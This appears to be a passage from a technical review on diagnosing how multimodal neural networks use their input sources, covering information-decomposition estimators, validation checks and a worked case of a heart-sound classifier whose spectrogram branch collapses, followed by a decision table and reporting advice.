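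Lyu, Clark and Raviv (2026), in *Closed-Form Gaussian Estimators for Multi-Source Partial Information Decomposition*, replace the search with direct formulas that work for any number of sources. They compare the real data with a hypothetical version in which the sources are independent once the target is known, and they count as synergy any information that the target's real relation to the sources adds. For the two thermometers with independent errors, the hypothetical version is the same as the real data, so there is no synergy, 0.208 bits of redundancy and 0.292 bits unique to each thermometer. BROJA gave 0.5 bits of redundancy and 0.292 bits of synergy. Their definition fits better than BROJA's if averaging shouldn't count as synergy.

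Computing the total synergy takes far less computation than splitting it by the number of sources involved. With 20 sources that are each a single number, the total needs a matrix with 20 rows, while the part for groups of ten needs one with about 1.8 million rows. Individual parts of this breakdown can be negative, and Lyu and colleagues deliberately define no redundancy for three or more sources.

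The formulas also fail when the sources determine the target exactly, as they do in a deterministic network. In that case, Lyu and colleagues add a small constant $\lambda$ to the diagonal of the covariance matrix, which has the same effect as adding noise. The constant then determines the result. If A and the target are the same Gaussian variable with variance 1, the estimated information is 2.8 bits with $\lambda = 0.01$ and 6.1 bits with $\lambda = 0.0001$. Liardi, Blackburne and colleagues had a related problem when their aggregate measure gave small amounts of higher-order information for a simple copying system. They traced these to nearly singular covariances, which arise when some variables almost determine others.

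### Checks before trusting a figure

Each estimator has its own weaknesses, so a good result on someone else's benchmark is not enough to trust it. The best test is to run the whole procedure on data with a known answer and the same number of examples and dimensions as the real data.

One can build test data with known answers from the real features. Randomly re-pairing the A and B features makes the sources independent, and splitting each source's examples into equal halves by their position along one direction in its feature space gives one fair bit per source. The correct answer is 1 bit unique to A if the target is A's bit, and 1 bit of synergy if the target is the exclusive-or of the two bits. Randomly flipping the exclusive-or target 40% of the time leaves 0.029 bits of synergy, which tests whether the estimator can detect a weak effect. Pairing features from the same class and using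 the class as the target gives a redundant case, as in the test with digits.

The next test shuffles the real targets across examples. This should reduce all the information to zero, so whatever the estimator still reports is bias and noise. Repeating the shuffle about 20 times gives a range, and an estimate from the unshuffled data that falls inside it is not evidence of information. A second shuffle tests synergy more specifically by exchanging B only among examples with the same target value. Each source keeps its own relation to the target, but the two become independent once the target is known, so synergy in Lyu and colleagues' sense should vanish. Synergy under BROJA may remain, because BROJA also counts the information gained by averaging two noisy copies of the target.

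The effect of sample size should be tested separately. Suppose the estimate is 0.80 bits from 2,500 examples, 0.60 from 5,000 and 0.50 from 10,000. Plotted against $1/N$, these values lie on a straight line that reaches 0.40 bits at $1/N = 0$, which is the estimate for unlimited data. Li and colleagues corrected their estimates this way, and the corrections were small. If the points curve, or the correction is larger than the effect, the extrapolation isn't reliable. For InfoNCE, the batch size should also be varied, in case the estimate is just rising with the cap.

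Several consistency tests can check an information estimator without knowing the true value. *MIST* (2025) applies them to pictures of digits by comparing each picture with a copy that shows only its top rows. The estimated information should not fall as more rows become visible, and adding a second copy with even fewer rows should not change it. Two independent pairs of picture and copy, taken together, should give twice the information of one pair. None of the estimators that Song and Ermon examined passed all their tests of this kind on images. They warn that passing is necessary for accuracy but doesn't prove it.

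Finally, the analyst can vary the number of dimensions. Adding columns of random noise to a source leaves its true information unchanged, so if the estimate rises with every added column, the estimator is fitting noise, and if it falls, the estimator is losing the signal. Removing dimensions cannot raise the true information, so an estimate that rises when they are removed is also wrong. For neural estimators, the analyst can also vary the size of the internal encoding. The estimate should rise until the encoding is large enough to capture the dependence and then level off. If it never levels off, either the dependence has too many dimensions for the available data or the estimator is overfitting.

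## A complete diagnosis, from test results to verdict

Khan and colleagues' heart-sound study applies removal, probing and retraining to one network, so we can follow the diagnosis from the first test to the verdict. *AudioFuse* (Siddiqui and Saha, 2025) introduced the network, which classifies heart recordings as normal or abnormal. One branch, a small transformer, processes a recording's spectrogram, the other, a convolutional network, processes the raw waveform, and a final classifier receives the features from both.

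Their joint network scored 0.8608, compared with 0.8223 for a network trained on the waveform alone and 0.8066 for one trained on the spectrogram alone. All scores here are the probability of ranking an abnormal recording above a normal one. They concluded that the two views complement each other, but they did not check this by removing either view from the trained network.

The spectrogram is computed from the waveform, so given the waveform, it adds exactly zero information about the diagnosis. It can still help by presenting the same information in a form that a network learns from more easily. The claim that the views are complementary is therefore a claim about usable information, and measuring mutual information in the data can't test it.

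Khan and colleagues rebuilt the network and trained it from ten random starts on PhysioNet/CinC 2016, a public collection of 3,240 recordings. All 301 recordings in the official validation set also appear in the training release, so the researchers made new splits and kept identical recordings in the same split. The spectrogram branch held 72.1% of the network's parameters.

### Three tests of one branch

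They call a branch *collapsed* only if it meets three criteria:

1. *Deletion.* Setting the branch's input to zero changes the joint score by less than 0.01 and by less than the standard deviation between training runs.
2. *Probe.* A linear probe on the branch's features scores at most 0.04 higher than a probe on an untrained copy with the same starting weights.
3. *Standalone training.* The same branch reaches a set score when trained alone, which for PhysioNet is 0.80.

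The spectrogram branch met all three.

| Measurement | Result | Reference |
|---|---|---|
| Change in joint score without the spectrogram | −0.0008 | Limit of 0.01 |
| Joint network without the waveform | 0.5011 | 0.5 for chance |
| Probe on the spectrogram branch | 0.7995 | 0.7903 for the untrained copy |
| Spectrogram branch trained alone | 0.9360 | 0.80 required |

The deletion result rules out combining, at least as measured by the score, because the score would have fallen if the network had needed anything from the spectrogram, alone or together with the waveform. Pooling could also leave the score unchanged, but a pooling network would still work with the spectrogram alone, and this one falls to chance. When both inputs are zero, every recording gets the same output and the score is 0.5. The interaction contrast is therefore 0.0008 − 0.5011 + 0.5, or almost exactly zero, which matches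 the copier's pattern.

The ranking score is a better metric here than accuracy. On the noisy copies, a second source leaves accuracy at 80% but raises the ranking score from 0.80 to 0.896, because cases where both sources show 1 now rank above cases where they disagree. A spectrogram that only made the predictions more reliable would therefore probably have affected the score.

To check that zeroing did not cause the result, Khan and colleagues also replaced a branch's features with their training average and with features from other recordings. With zeroing and both of these replacements, the score stayed between 0.4522 and 0.5437, compared with about 0.4645 for an untrained network. The replaced branch must be the waveform, since removing the spectrogram leaves the score near 0.94. Using features from other recordings is the most informative test, because the classifier then receives a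 real spectrogram together with realistic waveform features from the wrong recording. The averager would still score 0.875 on exact copies in this test.

A branch that scores near chance inside the joint network may still have learned something. The shared classifier may be unsuited to a single source, which might also explain the low text score Kenneth and colleagues found. Or the classifier may mask useful features in the branch, as Chaudhuri and colleagues propose for collapsed sources. In either case, a probe on the branch should score clearly higher than one on an untrained copy.

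The trained branch did not score reliably higher than its untrained copy. The difference was 0.0092 (95% confidence interval −0.0139 to 0.0324), and the trained branch did worse in three of the ten runs. A probe on the branch trained alone scored 0.9164, 0.1261 above the untrained copy, so masked features are an unlikely explanation.

The untrained copy's high score may come mostly from differences between data collections, not from signs of heart abnormalities. PhysioNet merges six smaller collections with different shares of abnormal recordings, and predicting from the collection alone scores 0.7871 on another of Khan and colleagues' splits. A probe that identified the collection would therefore do about as well as the probe on the untrained copy. Repeating the probes within each collection would remove this shortcut.

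When trained alone, the spectrogram branch scored between 0.929 and 0.942 in all ten runs, which rules out an uninformative spectrogram or a branch that can't learn from it. But the branch was trained with a lower learning rate and more balanced sampling than the joint network. Khan and colleagues retrained the joint network with those settings, and its spectrogram-only score was still only 0.5056. The training settings accounted for just 0.0045 of a gap of more than 0.43. On held-out test recordings, the branch scored 0.9303 when trained alone and 0.4868 as part of the joint network.

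So the joint network discards the spectrogram, and its spectrogram branch has learned little or nothing that a linear probe can read.

The standalone criterion would not work for every task. If the target is the exclusive-or of two sources, a branch trained on only one of them stays at chance, even though the target depends on both. Khan and colleagues' rule would then not yield the diagnosis, even if the joint network had discarded the source. Visual question answering has the same problem, since a picture without a question rarely determines an answer. For such tasks, the reference should be another joint network that has been shown to use both sources.

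### Why the spectrogram lost

Khan and colleagues tracked how much each branch's weights changed, relative to their size, in each pass through the data. Over the first two passes, the waveform branch changed 8.3 times as much as the spectrogram branch. The joint network's spectrogram-only score peaked at 0.643 on average and did not exceed 0.696 in any run, so the spectrogram branch did not learn the task and then lose it.

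They then varied the branches' starting weights and learning rate, and whether the branches stayed frozen at first. The pretrained weights came from training each branch alone on the same task. The table shows the spectrogram-only scores.

| Frozen at first | Branch learning rate | Random start | Pretrained start |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | Full | 0.5011 | 0.8964 |
| No | One hundredth | 0.6697 | 0.9313 |
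| Yes | Full | 0.4061 | 0.9266 |
| Yes | One hundredth | 0.6868 | 0.9339 |

Changing only the starting weights raised the score from 0.50 to 0.90, which is 91% of the gain from changing all three. Khan and colleagues consider this consistent with an early imbalance in training. But the pretrained branch could already do the task, so the result mainly shows that joint training keeps and uses a branch that works. The rise to 0.67 with random weights and slower learning is also weak evidence for an early imbalance. The classifier may only have used the nearly untrained features, on which a probe already scores 0.79.

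Restoring the branch hardly improved the joint score, which rose from 0.9388 to 0.9479 when only the starting weights changed. Averaging the predictions of two separately trained networks worked about as well.

The tests so far don't show whether the network relied less on the spectrogram because its signal was harder to learn or because networks rely less on transformer branches than on convolutional ones. To find out, Khan and colleagues gave one view an artificial cue to the label, which the other branch could not detect, and retrained the network. They then repeated this with an equally informative cue in the other view.

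On ICBHI 2017, a collection of lung sounds, the branch that received the cue was stronger in every run. On PhysioNet, the cue competed with real heart sounds, from which the network could already score 0.943. In every run, the waveform branch stayed dominant when the spectrogram cue alone scored 0.825, but the spectrogram branch dominated when the cue scored 0.966 or 0.995. The architecture alone therefore doesn't determine which branch dominates, although each condition had only three runs.

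This result may not carry over to pretrained networks, such as the robot policy that discarded Xie and Alanwar's colored squares.

*UniMod* (2026) describes a related failure in a medical network that takes images and text. The joint loss fell to 0.026 during training while the image branch's loss stayed at 0.774, so the joint network could fit its training data without a useful image branch. But removing either input at test time sharply reduced its performance, so the network would not count as collapsed under Khan and colleagues' deletion criterion.

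### Two withheld diagnoses

On CirCor DigiScope, a collection of heart recordings with and without murmurs, the spectrogram branch again looked collapsed on the first two tests. A probe on it scored only 0.0120 higher than a probe on the untrained copy, compared with 0.0691 for the branch trained alone. But the plan also required the branch trained alone to beat a classifier built on conventional sound features by 0.05. It missed that margin on both the validation recordings, where it was ahead by 0.0477, and the test recordings, so Khan and colleagues withheld the diagnosis.

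The validation result fell short of passing by only 0.0023, and whether it passes depends on the baseline. Conventional features scored 0.7510 from the waveform and 0.7269 from the spectrogram. The branch scored 0.7988, so the reported margin matches the waveform baseline. Against the spectrogram baseline, the margin would have been 0.072, enough to pass on validation. CirCor is better described as undecided than as a case of the network using both views. On the test recordings, the joint network scored 0.5638 without the waveform, while the spectrogram branch trained alone scored 0.7169.

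On ICBHI, both branches came within 0.01 of a conventional baseline's score of 0.6340. The results did not establish that either branch could learn much more than simple features provide, so the criteria could not identify a missed opportunity.

### How far the result reaches

Khan and colleagues tested one family of architectures, trained from scratch, and found collapse on one dataset. The starting-weights experiment suggests that collapse may be less common in networks with pretrained branches, but those branches were pretrained on the same task and recordings, so general pretraining may not prevent collapse as well.

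PhysioNet's recordings also contain nothing above 1 kHz, but 69.6% of the spectrogram's frequency bands lie entirely above that. The spectrogram branch could still learn the task alone, but the empty bands may have slowed its learning early in joint training. On CirCor, removing the unused range changed the main comparisons by at most 0.008, so the empty bands are unlikely to be the full explanation.

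Khan and colleagues set several thresholds after at least some of the results were in. They added the 0.01 deletion limit after the experiments and set the 0.04 probe tolerance after earlier development runs. The timing makes little difference for PhysioNet, where the deletion effect is less than a tenth of its limit and even the upper end of the probe's confidence interval is within the tolerance. The standalone requirement of 0.80 is too lenient, because predicting from the source collection alone scores 0.79, but the branch passed it easily.

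The study doesn't show that Siddiqui and Saha's original network ignored its spectrograms. Their joint network beat the waveform network by 0.0385, while the rebuilt one beat it by only 0.0003 on test recordings. The two studies split the data differently, and Khan and colleagues can't say whether the split, the training recipe or collapse explains the difference. A deletion test on the original trained network could show whether it ignored its spectrograms.

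### A decision table

The table below gives the usual result of each test when source A is informative and source B is in doubt. "Held but unused" is a form of discarding in which B's branch has learned useful features but the output does not depend on them. If more than one row can produce a result, a letter in parentheses beside it shows which test to run next.

| Treatment of B | Remove B | Remove A, keep B | Output variance due to | Make B noisier | Probe on B's branch, against an untrained copy | Information about the output |
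|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooling | Little loss (R) | Above chance (R, C) | A and B (R) | Gradual shift toward A (C) | Gain (R) | Redundant, often some synergistic (C, P) |
| Combining separate parts | Large loss (P) | Above chance (R) | A and B (R) | B's part of the answer gets worse | Gain (R) | Unique to A and to B |
| Combining through interaction | Large loss (P) | Often chance (R) | Mostly interaction (R) | The whole answer gets worse | Gain (R) | Synergistic (P) |
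| Selecting | Little or moderate loss (R) | Above chance (R, C) | A and B, often interaction (R, C) | Gradual shift toward A (C) | Gain (R) | Mostly redundant (C) |
| Discarding | No loss (R) | Chance (R) | A only (U) | No change (U) | No gain | Nothing beyond A (U) |
| Held but unused | No loss (R) | Chance (R) | A only (U) | No change (U) | Gain (R) | Nothing beyond A (U) |

- *R: complete the removal test.* Score the network with both sources, each alone and neither, and calculate the contrast in bits. In the ideal case it is negative for pooling, zero for separate parts and positive for interaction. If removing B costs nothing and B alone gives chance performance, the network discards B.
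- *C: create a conflict.* Make two equally reliable sources disagree slightly. Pooling gives one cluster of intermediate answers, while selecting gives two clusters. If the answers are categories, degrade the weaker source and measure the log-odds, which should change under pooling but not when the network follows the stronger source.
- *P: project out the interaction.* Replace the output with its closest additive version. Performance should survive if the network pools or uses separate parts, and fall if it needs an interaction.
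- *U: compare with an untrained copy.* A clear gain for the trained branch means that it has learned B's content without the output using it.

For the heart-sound network, the first two columns rule out every verdict except "discarding" and "held but unused". The probe showed no meaningful gain, so the verdict is "discarding".

The probe has to test for the information in question. *The Visual Insensitivity Gap* (2026) examined 83 image questions on which one model's answers hardly responded to changes in the image. Linear probes on the image encoders of six vision-language models distinguished altered from unaltered images with 72 to 79% accuracy, and the paper concludes that the information was present but did not reach the output. But detecting that an image has changed doesn't show that the encoder kept the detail needed for the answer. A probe for that detail, compared with the same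 kind of probe on an untrained encoder, would be better evidence for "held but unused".

The result of an intervention also depends on the layer. Zhou, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models*, decoded evidence for the correct answer from intermediate layers of three models, but found that this evidence had little effect on the output until the final layers. A researcher who intervened only on the intermediate layers could miss this later effect and wrongly conclude that the model never uses the image.

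A verdict that a model selects one source holds only for the conditions tested. In *When Modalities Conflict* (2025), models followed a source less often as its uncertainty rose relative to the other's, but some still preferred the less certain source. *Same Semantics, Different Outcome* (2026) found that the preferred source changed with the dataset, the order of the inputs and the composition of the evidence. No single factor it examined reliably predicted the preference.

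For conflict tests, Scarfe recommends first simulating the whole experiment with artificial observers that average the sources, switch between them or use only the better one. If the planned number of trials is too small to tell these observers apart, it will also be too small to tell which strategy a real network uses.

### What a report should state

A report should specify what value replaced each missing source and whether the researchers inserted it at the input or in a hidden layer. It should also give the score for at least one realistic replacement, such as a shuffled source.

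A diagnosis should state the metric and why it suits the task, and give the raw scores behind any ratio. *Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026) shows how much such choices can matter. It searched GPT-2 small, an early language model, for the components responsible for one simple language task, using 15,840 combinations of published analysis settings. Of these, 7,561 produced a claim, and two randomly chosen combinations led to different claims 73.2% of the time. The most common claim placed the behavior in early layers, and the next most common placed it in late ones. Fixing the metric reduced disagreement more than fixing any other single choice, but only to 59.4%. The study covers one model and one task and doesn't measure the use of multiple inputs, but its settings include the same kinds of metrics, replacements and thresholds as a diagnosis of multiple inputs.

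The controls should include an untrained copy for every probe and a network trained on each source alone. Wu and colleagues show why the single-source networks matter. They trained a joint network on pairs of digit images, one colored and one gray. The colors predicted the digit in training but much less well afterwards. The joint network reached 45.26% accuracy, while a network trained on the gray images alone reached 99.14%. Hessel and Lee also recommend reporting the best joint network's additive projection. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) calls more generally for stated uncertainty and explicit computational null tests, which show what the method would find if there were nothing to find.

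Researchers should train several networks from different random starts and report every run, not just the mean. In Khan and colleagues' joint networks, the spectrogram-only score had a standard deviation of 0.1321 across runs. When they trained the spectrogram branch alone with the joint network's recipe, two of ten runs stalled at 0.790. If they had done only one of those two runs, the score would have fallen short of the required 0.80 and they would have withheld the diagnosis. Researchers should also report the training settings, because Wu and colleagues found that stronger regularization made their networks rely more on one source.

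Finally, researchers should fix the thresholds, baselines and exclusion rules before they see the results. *Rigor in AI* (2025) recommends preregistration because it limits selective reporting and hypotheses made up after the fact. If a threshold has to change, researchers should report both versions and whether the verdict changes. For CirCor, they would report the margins over both the waveform and spectrogram baselines.
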